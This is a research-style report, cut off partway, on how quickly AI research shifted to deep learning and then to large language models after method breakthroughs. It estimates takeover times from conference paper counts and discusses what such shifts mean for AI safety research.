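# How Fast Research Fields Change Course After a Method Breakthrough, and What AI Safety Research Loses

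## What counts as a method breakthrough, and how is a field's response measured?

A method breakthrough is a result showing that one instrument, algorithm or procedure clearly beats the established ones on problems that researchers in a field already care about. Papers, people and money usually then move towards the better method, at a speed that outsiders can estimate. Artificial intelligence (AI) has gone through several of these changes since the 1950s. Each one replaced some of the systems that AI safety researchers, who work on preventing harm from AI, were trying to understand.

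The definition requires that the new method be compared with existing methods on the same problem. A technique that opens up a new problem may matter a great deal, but it gives nobody working on the old problems a reason to switch to it. In AI, the comparison is usually made on a benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: a learning problem, a standard dataset split into a training set and an evaluation set, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In the MNIST benchmark, for example, the problem is to recognise handwritten digits, and the metric is accuracy on the evaluation images.

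Most sciences have no way to judge a new method as quickly as a benchmark does. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research, call the usual process "organic" evaluation. A few reviewers accept a paper, and the rest of the field then spends years adopting or ignoring it, weighing novelty, robustness, cost and other qualities. A benchmark reduces all this to one number, usually predictive accuracy. The score shows immediately which method did best, though that method may be worse than older ones at things the benchmark doesn't measure, such as explaining its answers.

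Any list of breakthroughs is biased because people tend to draw it up afterwards. In *Time for a Change*, an essay on how innovations spread, Grubler (1997) remarks that a realistic history of innovation would consist mostly of nonstarters. Techniques that won a contest but that few researchers then adopted seldom make the list, so speeds estimated from famous cases are probably too high.

### Scientific and technological paradigms

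The best-known account of how sciences change course is Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he thought scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", solving puzzles with shared theories, instruments and values that they do not question. Kuhn called this shared framework a paradigm, though he also used the word more narrowly for the model solutions that students learn to imitate. Scientists ignore or explain away anomalies, the results that do not fit, for as long as they can. If enough troublesome anomalies build up, scientists lose confidence in the framework and a crisis begins. A revolution follows if a rival framework takes over. Kuhn held that the old and new frameworks are "incommensurable", meaning that scientists have no common measure for comparing their theories. He also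 held that some earlier explanations are lost in the change, which is now called Kuhn-loss.

A technological paradigm, a weaker notion than Kuhn's, is the set of tools and procedures that a field shares for building its systems. The term goes back at least to the economist Dosi (1982), in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*. The essay *Conceptual issues in AI safety* adopts a version of it for AI and explicitly sets aside Kuhn's claim about incommensurability. This report uses the term in that sense. Two image classifiers built on quite different principles can still be compared by their scores on the same test. A change of tools also doesn't require a crisis, since researchers may be content with their methods until a better one turns up. The part of Kuhn's story that best fits a method breakthrough is his account of young sciences, in which one school solves the problems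 it shares with its rivals so impressively that it draws their adherents away.

Something like Kuhn-loss can still occur. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2020), in *AI Paradigms and AI Safety*, note that people can follow a simple decision-tree classifier fairly easily, whereas a deep neural network doing the same job is hard to interpret. They separate the technique (decision tree, neural network) from what they call the artefact, the kind of system people build with it (classifier, agent, conversation partner). A field can change either while keeping the other. They also distinguish paradigms, which involve long-term commitments, from trends that may fade within a few years.

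### AI's methods and AI safety research

From the 1950s to the late 1980s, AI researchers worked mainly on symbolic programs, in which people write facts and rules and a computer reasons with them. Statistical learning, which uses probability and statistics to fit a model to examples, became more common after US government funders pushed the field towards benchmarks in the late 1980s.

Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers, which learn useful features from raw data instead of relying on specialists to design them. Accounts of it usually start with AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. The transformer is a neural network design introduced in 2017 for machine translation. Its "attention" mechanism lets the network weigh each word in a passage against the others. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) describes how the transformer then spread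 to other tasks, displacing recurrent networks in language processing and convolutional networks in image work.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, nearly always a transformer, that developers train on large amounts of text and then tune by further training. Since 2024, developers have also trained LLMs to reason at length by having them write out many intermediate steps and rewarding them when the final answer is correct.

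These methods nest inside one another. A transformer is a deep neural network, so a researcher counting network designs would record a large change when transformers arrived, while one counting deep learning papers would record none. Any estimate of how fast a field changed depends on which of these the researcher calls "the method".

AI safety research tries to find out how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Safety researchers test systems for dangerous behaviour, try to make them pursue the goals their designers intended, study what happens inside them, and look for ways to ensure that people can correct or stop them. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues define the field broadly, including accidents, negligence, malicious use and deliberate attacks. A narrower definition would leave fewer papers to count. *Conceptual issues in AI safety* sorts the work by time horizon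 into practical faults in systems already in use, risks from more powerful future systems, and theoretical work on machines of superhuman intelligence. *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety* describes a common strategy of studying problems that researchers expect in advanced AI in current systems. One worry about this strategy is a paradigmatic gap, in which the problems or the solutions belong to a technology that is no longer used by the time they are needed.

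### Shares and counts

The simplest measure of a field's response is the share of its papers that use a method. It can behave very differently from the yearly number of papers. Take an invented field that grows tenfold in ten years while the users of its old method carry on as before:

| Year | All papers | Papers using the old method | Old method's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
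| 5 | 3,200 | 400 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 400 | 4% |

In this case, the old method's users publish as much as ever and may notice little difference at their own workshops. But their share of the field's papers has fallen from 40% to 4% because all the growth has been in work using other methods, not because anyone abandoned the old one.

Grubler prefers shares for the same reason when studying competing technologies. Americans kept buying more cars long after cars had replaced horses, so the number of cars reflects both replacement and growth, while their share reflects only replacement. The count is better for judging whether enough people still work on a method to preserve knowledge of it.

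### The logistic curve and takeover time

When a new method displaces an old one, its share often traces an S: slow growth, then fast, then slow again as few holdouts remain. The standard formula for this is the logistic curve,

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

where s is the new method's share at time t, t0 is the date at which the share reaches one half, and k sets the steepness. The curve follows from assuming that the share grows at the rate k·s·(1 − s). Growth then depends both on existing users, who spread the method, and on non-users, who have yet to take it up, and it is fastest when the field is evenly split.

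It is hard to judge k by looking at an S. The trick is to work with odds, the new method's share divided by everyone else's:

s / (1 − s) = e^(k(t − t0))

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

ln(s / (1 − s)) = k(t − t0)

which is a straight line in t with slope k. If a field's data, plotted this way, lie close to a line, the logistic curve describes them well.

Takeover time is the number of years a method needs to go from 10% to 90% of a field's papers. At 10% the odds are 1/9 and at 90% they are 9. The log-odds therefore rise from −ln 9 to ln 9, a distance of 2 ln 9, which equals ln 81 or about 4.4. At k units a year this takes

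takeover time = ln(81) / k ≈ 4.4 / k

Suppose a method's share of a field's papers rises from 5% to 20% in three years. Its log-odds rise from −2.94 to −1.39, a slope (k) of about 0.52 a year. At that rate, its takeover time (from 10% to 90% of papers) is about eight and a half years. By the same measure, Grubler gives twelve years for cars replacing horses in the United States, which corresponds to a k of about 0.37, or odds that grow about 44% a year.

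The measure starts at 10%, so it leaves out the time the method spent in obscurity after the breakthrough. That time can be long. On a logistic curve, the climb from 1% to 50% takes about as long as the climb from 10% to 90%.

The formula also assumes that the new method will eventually take over the whole field. Grubler's version adds a ceiling and measures the time from 10% to 90% of that ceiling. A method that levels off at 60% of papers has a duration in Grubler's sense, but it has no takeover time as defined here because it never reaches 90% of papers. Early data do little to distinguish these cases (the two points in the example above fit a ceiling of 60% or 100% perfectly). When several methods compete at once, as four processes did in American steelmaking, one can rise and fall without ever dominating.

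### What the measures capture and miss

To calculate a share, somebody has to decide which papers use the method. The cheapest way is to search titles and abstracts for its name. Belfiore, Salatino and Osborne (2022), in *Characterising Research Areas in the field of AI*, gathered 257,000 papers by searching for "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "deep learning" and "data science". A paper that used a neural network to read X-rays and mentioned none of the four phrases would not be among them. I would expect this error to change with time, but

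 its direction is uncertain. Authors advertise a method while it is a selling point, sometimes when it plays only a small part in the work, and many stop naming it once everybody uses it. A word count can then level off while actual use is still rising.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues matched lists of terms against the titles, abstracts and metadata of about 11,000 research papers in AI Topics, an archive of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. One paper could fall under several techniques, and they scaled the categories to add up to 100%, so the resulting figures are closer to shares of mentions than to shares of papers. They acknowledge that the archive may lack the venues where researchers publish on safe reinforcement learning, in which case poor indexing would make the subject look neglected.

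A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur together, so researchers do not have to choose search terms in advance. It treats each group as a topic and describes every paper as a mixture of topics. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, applied one to the titles and abstracts of 494,311 AI papers from 1990 to 2021. They tried seven topic counts between 50 and 500, chose 150 as the best balance between keeping each topic coherent and keeping topics distinct, and named each topic by hand.

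Those choices reintroduce human judgement. In Belfiore and colleagues' results, the multilayer perceptron, an early kind of neural network, is a declining topic, while deep neural networks, its descendants, are a rising one. Someone measuring the takeover by "neural networks" would have to decide whether to combine the two. Clustering methods can also drop a subject altogether. Data mining disappears from the last two periods of the analysis, which the researchers attribute to the sensitivity of their algorithm.

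Counts from a fixed list of conferences can also miss papers on a new method, because its supporters may found their own conference. Deep learning researchers did this in 2013 with the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

Citations, unlike paper counts, measure attention. Raw totals favour older papers and crowded subjects, so *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025), a study of careers during the turn to deep learning, ranks each paper against others from the same conference and year. But a paper's rank can fall even when it is cited as much as before, because papers on the new method are cited more. Citations also take years to accumulate, and authors cite work they reject or have barely used.

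Bao and colleagues followed researchers instead of papers. They tracked 5,359 people who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012. For each later year, they used software to score how similar in meaning each researcher's new titles and abstracts were to that person's earlier ones. Comparing a few new papers with many earlier ones would artificially lower the score, so they drew equal-sized samples 1,000 times and averaged the results.

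The score detects a change of method even when the researcher keeps the same problem. It shows how far a researcher moved but not in which direction, so a move from one statistical method to another lowers it just as a move to deep learning does. It also requires papers from at least two different years, and only about 2,800 of the 5,359 researchers appear in the regressions that rely on it. Researchers who left both conferences can't be tracked, whether they quit research or published elsewhere. Two people may also share a name. Bao and colleagues checked 100 authors by hand and found that 96 matched.

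Grants show where funders have committed money, but their dates depend as much on application rounds and review panels as on scientific opinion. Bao and colleagues cite evidence that funders take up new approaches more slowly than conferences and journals do. Grant databases also miss most of what companies spend on their own research. Job advertisements show which skills employers want, but they leave out existing staff who retrain, and one advertisement may lead to several hires or none.

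### Conversion and entry

A new method's share of papers can rise through conversion, when existing researchers switch to it, or through entry, when newcomers arrive already using it. Paper counts cannot distinguish between the two.

In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 50 use a new method. Over five years, 250 of the others switch to it, another 150 nonusers leave the field, and 1,150 people join, 900 of them using the new method. Now 1,200 of the field's 2,000 researchers, or 60%, use it. Newcomers account for 900 of the 1,150 additional users, and converts for the other 250. The share could also have risen from 5% to 60% without anyone joining or leaving, if 550 of the original 1,000 researchers had switched. Distinguishing these histories requires records that follow individuals, and even those can be misleading for joint papers. A professor named on a student's deep learning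 paper looks like a convert, although the student may have brought the method and done the work.

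## How fast did AI research turn to deep learning, and then to large language models?

After 2012, deep learning spread through computer-vision papers at a rate that implies a takeover time of roughly three to four years. A decade later, LLMs spread through the main conference for language research at about the same rate, but more slowly through machine learning as a whole. These estimates come from counting words in titles, abstracts and keywords, and modest changes to the words or years chosen can double them.

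### What AlexNet showed

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Teams in the contest wrote programs that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after learning from about 1.2 million labelled examples. A program got five guesses for each test photograph, and its "top-5 error" was the percentage of photographs for which all five were wrong. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports a top-5 error of 15.3% for AlexNet and 26.2% for the second-best entry.

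The contest had begun only in 2010, and no other team had yet got its error below 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* uses a slightly higher error for AlexNet, 16.4%, and finds that the network made three years of progress at once, based on the earlier trend in the error rate. Using the logarithm of the error gives four years, and using the reciprocal gives six. The last two measures may be fairer, since cutting the error from 2% to 1% is much harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%. But all three estimates rely on a trend from only two earlier contests, which is very little data.

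Most vision researchers had not expected a neural network to win. They thought people had to design a vision system carefully by hand, using a detailed understanding of the task. In a prologue to a later reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that the leading vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer, on the grounds that a system that learned everything from examples gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

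Researchers also had practical reasons to doubt neural networks. In the 1980s they had been excited by backpropagation, an algorithm that works out how each connection in a network contributes to its errors, but they found networks with many layers very hard to train. Many concluded that it was too difficult. Koch and Peterson add that training was slow on ordinary processors and took a lot of fiddling, with no guarantee of finding the best solution. By the early 2000s many researchers preferred support vector machines, a statistical method for separating examples into classes, which performed well and came with mathematical guarantees.

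Koch and Peterson describe AlexNet as nearly identical to LeNet, which LeCun built in 1989, except in size. LeNet had about 10,000 adjustable parameters and AlexNet had 60 million. Training AlexNet took five to six days on two graphics cards, which were designed for video games and can do many calculations in parallel. Until shortly before AlexNet, most collections of labelled images had held only tens of thousands of pictures. The sceptics had been largely right about the networks that people could train in the 1990s, but the contest showed that their conclusion did not hold for much larger ones.

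Researchers took a little longer to accept that AlexNet's success would extend to other tasks. Labelling a whole photograph is easier than finding every object in it, and nobody knew at first whether other groups could get similar results on harder problems. Within a year or two, researchers had adapted AlexNet's design to object detection and beaten the established methods there too.

### Neural networks surge while their rivals stay level

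Koch and Peterson estimated the number of AI papers on each of several machine-learning methods from 1993 to 2018. Before 2012, the most popular method kept changing. Decision trees and Bayesian networks, whose reasoning people can inspect, were popular in the early 1990s. Support vector machines overtook them in the mid-1990s, and a more flexible family of Bayesian models caught up with support vector machines in the 2000s. All these methods were reasonably competitive in accuracy, so researchers could choose between them for other reasons, including fashion.

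Publication on neural networks rose sharply in 2013. On these estimates, researchers were still publishing on the older methods at about the old rate five years after AlexNet, but the field was growing exponentially, so those methods' share of it shrank. Koch and Peterson say that the rivals "effectively faded away", which is fair as a description of their importance in the field but not of how much work continued on them.

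Measures of relative prominence show the decline more directly. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) scored keywords in papers from two large conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI, from 2000 to 2018. Terms scored higher if they were frequent in some papers and rare in the rest. Terms for the main kinds of deep network hardly appeared before 2012 and were common afterwards, while Bayesian methods and support vector machines became less prominent.

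Bao and colleagues measured how far the older machine-learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, moved towards ICLR, the deep learning conference. They extracted ten distinctive keywords from each abstract and compared how often each ICLR keyword appeared at ICLR and at the other two conferences in the same year. The gap narrowed over a decade. The 50 keywords most typical of ICLR also became more common at ICML and NeurIPS, so the narrowing was not only due to ICLR becoming more like them. The keyword counts could reflect either reviewers coming to favour deep learning or authors sending the same kind of work to all three conferences.

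Raw totals are less informative. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) cites a count in which deep learning papers on arXiv, a public archive where researchers post papers before peer review, grew almost sixfold in five years, or about 43% a year. But AI papers of every kind were increasing on arXiv over the same period, and more researchers were choosing to post there.

Rival methods had recovered after earlier swings of fashion, but this time they did not. Koch and Peterson's explanation is that benchmarks had made accuracy the main test of a contribution. Deep networks kept getting more accurate as researchers gave them more data and computing power, while the other methods could not exploit graphics cards or huge datasets to the same extent. The safest way to publish was to start from the best existing network and improve it a little. In *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*,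 a later version of their study, they call this a symbiosis, in which benchmarks favoured deep learning and researchers relied on benchmarks because deep networks are so hard to understand that there were few other ways to judge them.

Some researchers objected that the field was giving up on understanding why its methods worked. In 2017, while accepting a NeurIPS award for their 2007 paper on making an older method faster, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy because it worked but nobody could explain why. LeCun replied that avoiding a method because it lacks a theory is like looking for lost keys under the street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere. Neither side disputed that deep networks scored better on the benchmarks, but they disagreed about how much that should count.

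### Takeover time in computer vision

The simplest data for estimating the speed of the change come from a blog post by the vision researcher Jordi Pont-Tuset. In 2016 he searched the titles of papers at the field's main conferences for "deep", "cnn" (short for convolutional neural network), "convolutional" and "neural network". The table below shows his counts for CVPR, the largest annual vision conference. The last column gives the log-odds, whose yearly rise determines the takeover time.

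| Conference | Matching titles | All papers | Share | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR 2013 | 4 | 471 | 0.8% | −4.76 |
| CVPR 2014 | 20 | 540 | 3.7% | −3.26 |
| CVPR 2015 | 87 | 602 | 14.5% | −1.78 |
| CVPR 2016 | 151 | 643 | 23.5% | −1.18 |

From 2013 to 2015 the log-odds rose by 2.98, or 1.49 a year. Getting from 10% to 90% takes a rise of 4.39, so the takeover time at that rate is 2.9 years. The log-odds rose by almost the same amount in each of the two years, as expected on a logistic curve. If they had kept rising at that rate, 43% of titles would have matched in 2016.

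The actual figure was 23.5%. From 2015 to 2016 the log-odds rose by only 0.60, which implies a takeover time of 7.4 years. Taking all three years together gives a takeover time of 3.7 years.

Such a short series is easy to misread, as Pont-Tuset's commentary shows. The share at ICCV, a vision conference held every other year, was also 14.5% in late 2015, and he wondered whether deep learning had reached a plateau. Six months later, after seeing the CVPR figure, he called the apparent plateau a "short pit stop". He suggested that deep learning might have saturated classic problems such as object detection and begun to spread to the rest of the field. ICCV's figures, 7 of 455 papers in 2013 and 76 of 526 in 2015, give a takeover time of 3.7 years.

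The estimate is fragile partly because only four titles matched at CVPR in 2013. With six matches, the figure for 2013 to 2015 would be 3.4 years, and with two it would be 2.4. Authors also submit papers to CVPR about seven months before it meets, so few of them could have responded in their 2013 papers to a contest result from the previous autumn.

Counting title words also misses papers that use a neural network without naming it in the title. Some errors go the other way, because a few "convolutional" methods are not neural networks, but these are probably much rarer. A constant undercount barely distorts the growth estimate at low shares, but at higher shares it can create the appearance of a slowdown that never happened. If only a third of deep learning papers at CVPR had one of the four terms in the title, the share of matching titles could never exceed 33%, and growth would appear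 to slow as the share neared that limit. Multiplying the counts by three to correct for this would put deep learning at 43% of papers in 2015 and 70% in 2016. The takeover time would then fall from 2.9 to 2.6 years on the 2013 to 2015 figures, and from 7.4 to 3.9 years on the 2015 to 2016 figures.

One way to check is to count diagrams of neural networks instead of mentions. *Delineating Knowledge Domains in the Scientific Literature Using Visual Information* (2019) describes a classifier trained to recognise these diagrams and run on 60,000 figures from computer science papers. The researchers reasoned that an author can mention neural networks with almost no effort but has to work to draw one. A diagram is therefore better evidence that the method matters to the paper, though many papers that use a standard network will not include a diagram of it.

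Computer vision seems to have taken three to four years to turn to deep learning. The period before the main shift was also short. The share of matching CVPR titles passed 10% in early 2015 (interpolating between the available figures), about two and a half years after the contest.

Language researchers seem to have turned to deep learning somewhat later. *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023) analyses the titles of papers that language researchers cite, grouping the citing papers into four periods. Words such as "neural", "deep", "embeddings" and "attention" were much more common in cited titles in the last period, 2016 to 2021, than in 2010 to 2015. The periods are too long to give a takeover time, and citations lag behind the research.

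### One method, many topics

A field that adopts a single method might be expected to become less varied. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, found that for several years the opposite happened. They used a topic model to sort AI papers posted on arXiv up to August 2020 into several hundred topics, and then measured diversity in three ways:

- **Balance** depends on how evenly papers are spread across topics.
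- **Weitzman diversity** adds up how different the topics are from one another, ignoring how many papers each has.
- **Rao–Stirling diversity** combines the two. It adds up p_i × p_j × d_ij over every pair of topics, where p_i and p_j are the topics' shares and d_ij is the distance between them. Two topics are close if they often occur in the same papers.

Balance and Rao–Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017. Weitzman diversity grew and levelled off earlier, though in one version it rose again before dropping in 2020. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with a broader definition of AI, with a different topic model, and with equal numbers of papers from each year in case the recent boom had distorted the topics. They generally found the same rise in the mid-2010s, followed by stagnation and in some cases decline.

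This can be consistent with Koch and Peterson's description of the field after 2012 as a "monoculture", because their claim concerns methods, while many of the topics in the model are subjects such as medical scans, recommender systems or self-driving cars. A field can spread across more subjects while settling on one method. For example, an invented field might start with two equally popular subjects and five equally popular methods. Later it has five equally popular subjects, but 90% of its papers use the same method and the other four methods share the remainder. The Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of the squared shares. In this example it falls from 0.5 to 0.2 for subjects, which means they have become more diverse, and rises from 0.2 to 0.81 for methods.

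Some of the topics are methods, and on these the two studies largely agree. Klinger and colleagues found that topics typical of computer vision and language research gained share, while those typical of symbolic AI and of statistical learning outside deep learning lost it. New kinds of deep network may also have added to the measured diversity, because a topic model can split recurrent networks and reinforcement learning into separate topics even when both belong to the deep learning boom.

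Diversity rose between 2012 and 2017, when Koch and Peterson say researchers were still exploring new network designs. It stalled after the transformer appeared in 2017. From then until 2021, they see essentially no major innovation in design, as researchers concentrated on making networks bigger. Neither study shows that the transformer caused the stall, but both suggest that the field narrowed more in the late 2010s than in the first years after AlexNet.

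### The turn to large language models

Koch and Peterson trace the path from AlexNet to LLMs through two results from Google. In 2013, Google researchers showed that a network could learn useful relationships between words by predicting words in ordinary text. Nobody had to label the text by hand, so an enormous amount was available for training. The second result, the transformer, made much better use of that text but needed far more computing power for long passages.

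*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) covers 80,814 papers published between 2017 and 2025 at five leading conferences: ACL for language, CVPR for vision, and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS for machine learning in general. Software extracted key phrases from each paper's title, added the authors' own keywords where available, and merged different names for the same thing. In each year through 2022, fewer than 340 papers had a keyword containing "language model". There were 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025.

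Khanbayov and Kurban call this a phase transition, by analogy with water suddenly freezing. They contrast it with steady growth, for which their main example is reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The number of papers on it rose from about 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025.

These counts grew partly because the five conferences grew, from a combined 8,733 accepted papers in 2022 to 12,121 in 2023 and 19,800 in 2025. Language models went from under 4% of papers in 2022 to about 8% in 2023 and 19% in 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of language model papers almost quadrupled, but their share rose by a factor of 2.4. Reinforcement learning's share rose only from 5.6% in 2017 to 6.1% in 2025, so nearly all of its "compounding growth" came from the conferences accepting more papers.

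Diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise step by step, spread quickly at first, but their share of papers seems to have levelled off at around a tenth. Their count rose from about 128 papers in 2022 to 757 in 2023, 1,696 in 2024 and 2,101 in 2025. Their share rose from 1.5% in 2022 to 6.2% in 2023 and 11.8% in 2024, then fell to 10.6% in 2025. The 2022 and 2023 figures alone would have given a takeover time of 2.9 years, the same as for deep learning at CVPR from 2013 to 2015. The share probably levelled off because diffusion models are very good at generating images but most AI papers are about something else.

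### Was the second turn faster?

Khanbayov and Kurban rank the turn to LLMs among the fastest and most sweeping changes in AI research. They acknowledge that their data begin in 2017, so they cannot compare this turn with the earlier one to deep learning. Takeover times allow at least a rough comparison of the two.

For *LLLMs*, a survey of research on the limitations of LLMs, Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched paper titles and abstracts for any of 90 terms. The list is broad and includes names for LLMs, older and smaller language models, training techniques and phrases such as "commonsense reasoning". At ACL, 294 of 1,032 papers matched in 2022 and 1,483 of 1,916 in 2024. The survey has similar figures for EMNLP, another large conference on language processing, and for ICLR and arXiv.

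| Where, and what was counted | Years | Share | Takeover time | Counts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR, deep learning words in titles | 2013–2016 | 0.8% to 23.5% | 3.7 years | Pont-Tuset |
| ICCV, deep learning words in titles | 2013–2015 | 1.5% to 14.4% | 3.7 years | Pont-Tuset |
| ACL, keyword "large language models" | 2022–2025 | 0.3% to 9.8% | 3.7 years | Khanbayov and Kurban |
| ACL, any of 90 terms | 2022–2024 | 28% to 77% | 4.1 years | Kostikova and colleagues |
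| EMNLP, any of 90 terms | 2022–2024 | 38% to 81% | 4.5 years | Kostikova and colleagues |
| arXiv AI categories, any of 90 terms | 2022–2024 | 11% to 32% | 6.4 years | Kostikova and colleagues |
| ICLR, any of 90 terms | 2022–2024 | 13% to 30% | 8.5 years | Kostikova and colleagues |
| Five conferences, keyword containing "language model" | 2023–2025 | 8% to 19% | 8.7 years | Khanbayov and Kurban |

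Deep learning and LLMs seem to have spread about equally fast in the subfields where each breakthrough happened. The adoption rates for deep learning in vision research and LLMs in language research both imply takeover in about four years. Across AI as a whole, the rate for LLMs implies six to nine years, if they take over at all. A fair comparison across AI would need similar figures for deep learning in the mid-2010s, including from the subfields that adopted it late.

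The two ACL rows agree even though the counts behind them are very different, which is reassuring. One count has LLMs in about a tenth of ACL papers in 2025, and the other has related terms in three-quarters of ACL papers in 2024. The first is certainly too low, because it starts from only five papers in 2022 and because Khanbayov and Kurban treated "large language model" and "large language models" as separate keywords when they looked at conferences individually. The second is probably too high, especially at the start, because some of the 2022 matches were papers about older language models. The two teams also disagree on how many papers ACL published in 2023 (3,113 or 1,977), presumably because they included different parts of the programme, though their totals for ICLR match exactly.

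Part of the shift to LLMs was a change of name. Khanbayov and Kurban found that "pre-trained language models" peaked as a topic at ACL in 2021, after which the broader LLM label absorbed it. A researcher who worked on those models in 2021 and on LLMs in 2023 kept using the transformer, the text data and much of the software. Vision researchers who gave up hand-designed features for deep networks probably had more to learn. Work on older language problems also continued. Neural machine translation peaked at 64 ACL papers in 2019 and has been roughly flat since 2022, so its share has shrunk as the conference has grown.

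Language researchers also changed where they published. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) tracks active language researchers and finds that the share of their papers at ACL and its sister conferences fell from about 80% in 2015–2020 to 63% in 2025, while the share at general machine-learning conferences rose from about 4% to 31%. If the people who moved were especially likely to work on LLMs, counts at ACL understate how fast language research changed, and part of the rise at NeurIPS and ICLR came from language researchers arriving rather than machine-learning researchers changing their methods.

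LLMs also have no equivalent of the 2012 contest from which to measure the initial delay. OpenAI released GPT-3, the first LLM to attract wide attention, in 2020, and ChatGPT in late 2022. Language models' share of papers at the five conferences passed 10% between the 2023 and 2025 meetings. That was at least three years after GPT-3, which would make the early response slower than the one to AlexNet. The delay could have been under two years if measured from ChatGPT. But GPT-3 is arguably the better match for AlexNet, because ChatGPT was a product that made an existing method easy to use.

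### Can publication data warn of the next turn?

Khanbayov and Kurban also tried to identify topics that were about to take off. A topic met their early-warning signature if it had first reached three papers a year within the previous three years, had grown at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years, had appeared at three or more of the five conferences, and had between 5 and 300 papers a year. They set the thresholds using data from 2017 to 2021, applied them to 223 topics as of 2022, and checked which of these topics at least tripled their 2022 paper count in any year from 2023 to 2025.

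| | Tripled | Did not triple |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in 2022 | 19 | 52 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 |

Of the 71 flagged topics, 19 tripled, a precision of 27%. Thirty topics tripled overall, so the signature identified 63% of them (its recall). The base rate was 13.5%, so a flagged topic was about twice as likely to triple as one picked at random. The 52 flagged topics that did not triple included federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. The signature missed interpretability, the study of how AI systems reach their outputs, which grew 4.4-fold but was too old to meet the first condition.

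Even this modest success is probably overstated. Khanbayov and Kurban chose the four conditions after studying five past surges, including those of LLMs and of a 3D graphics technique that took off in 2024. Both surges fall partly in the test years, so the test was not entirely independent, even though the thresholds were. Tripling is also a low bar. The conferences grew 2.3-fold between 2022 and 2025, so a topic could triple its paper count by 2025 while increasing its share by only about a third. A topic could also triple from 10 papers to 30 and still be far from changing how a field works.

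The signature flags 126 topics in the 2025 data. If its precision holds, about 34 of them will triple. The strongest signal is "reasoning", which grew from 47 papers in 2024 to 216 in 2025, about 1% of the total. Khanbayov and Kurban link this growth to LLMs that work through intermediate steps before answering, and suggest that the topic could reach 500 papers a year by 2026 or 2027. Their table has no papers under this keyword in 2023, which must partly reflect how the software assigned labels, since AI researchers have studied reasoning from the beginning. Several overlapping keywords for AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by using tools and taking actions) add up to more than 150 papers in 2025.

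Most of the flagged topics extend LLMs or concern how to use them. A possible exception is the state space model, a network design that carries forward a compact running summary, avoiding the steep rise in computation that transformers need for long texts. The number of papers on it grew from 11 in 2024 to 42 in 2025, or 0.2% of the total. Deep learning had a larger share of titles at CVPR in 2013, a few months after AlexNet.

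## How long did earlier changes of method take?

Earlier changes of method took from a few years to several decades, depending partly on when one starts counting. Computational linguists, who write programs that process human language, needed up to ten years to move from hand-written rules to statistics. Geologists accepted that continents move within about five years of the decisive evidence, but more than fifty years after Alfred Wegener began arguing for it. Other sciences have been taking up machine learning for decades, but it still appears in only a small minority of their papers. The evidence is patchier than for deep learning, and in geology it consists of recollections and histories rather than counts.

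### From rules to statistics in language research

Until the late 1980s, most computational linguists tried to give computers knowledge of language by writing grammars, dictionaries and rules of inference. Statistical programs instead estimate probabilities from a large collection of text or recordings. One of the simplest, the n-gram model, predicts each word from the few words before it.

The linguist Noam Chomsky had objected in the 1950s that such models could never capture the whole of English grammar. In "the man who said that the roads were icy is arriving today", the verb "is" has to agree with "man", although seven words stand between them. However many previous words the model uses, some sentences will need more. Church (2007), one of the researchers who brought statistics back into the field, accepts in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* that Chomsky was right about this, but reports that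 links between nearby words turned out to matter much more often. Attempts to handle the rare distant links usually broke more sentences than they fixed.

Statistical methods had their first public success in speech recognition. In 1985 DARPA, the US military's research agency, had only a small budget for the subject, and its programme manager Allen Sears proposed making researchers compete for it. According to Koch and Peterson, teams would write programs to transcribe recordings they had not heard. The team that got the most words right would win the grant, but every team would have to share its methods.

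Charles Wayne, another DARPA manager, ran the first contest in 1987 with two entries, a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University and a hidden Markov model from the company BBN Technologies. A hidden Markov model treats speech as the output of a chain of unseen states. It learns from recordings how likely each state is to follow another and to produce a given sound. BBN's model won narrowly. Five more teams joined in 1988, and this time the statistical model beat the rule-based one easily. Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s, but theory-minded linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering", and until the 1980s computers were too slow and digital recordings too scarce to train large ones.

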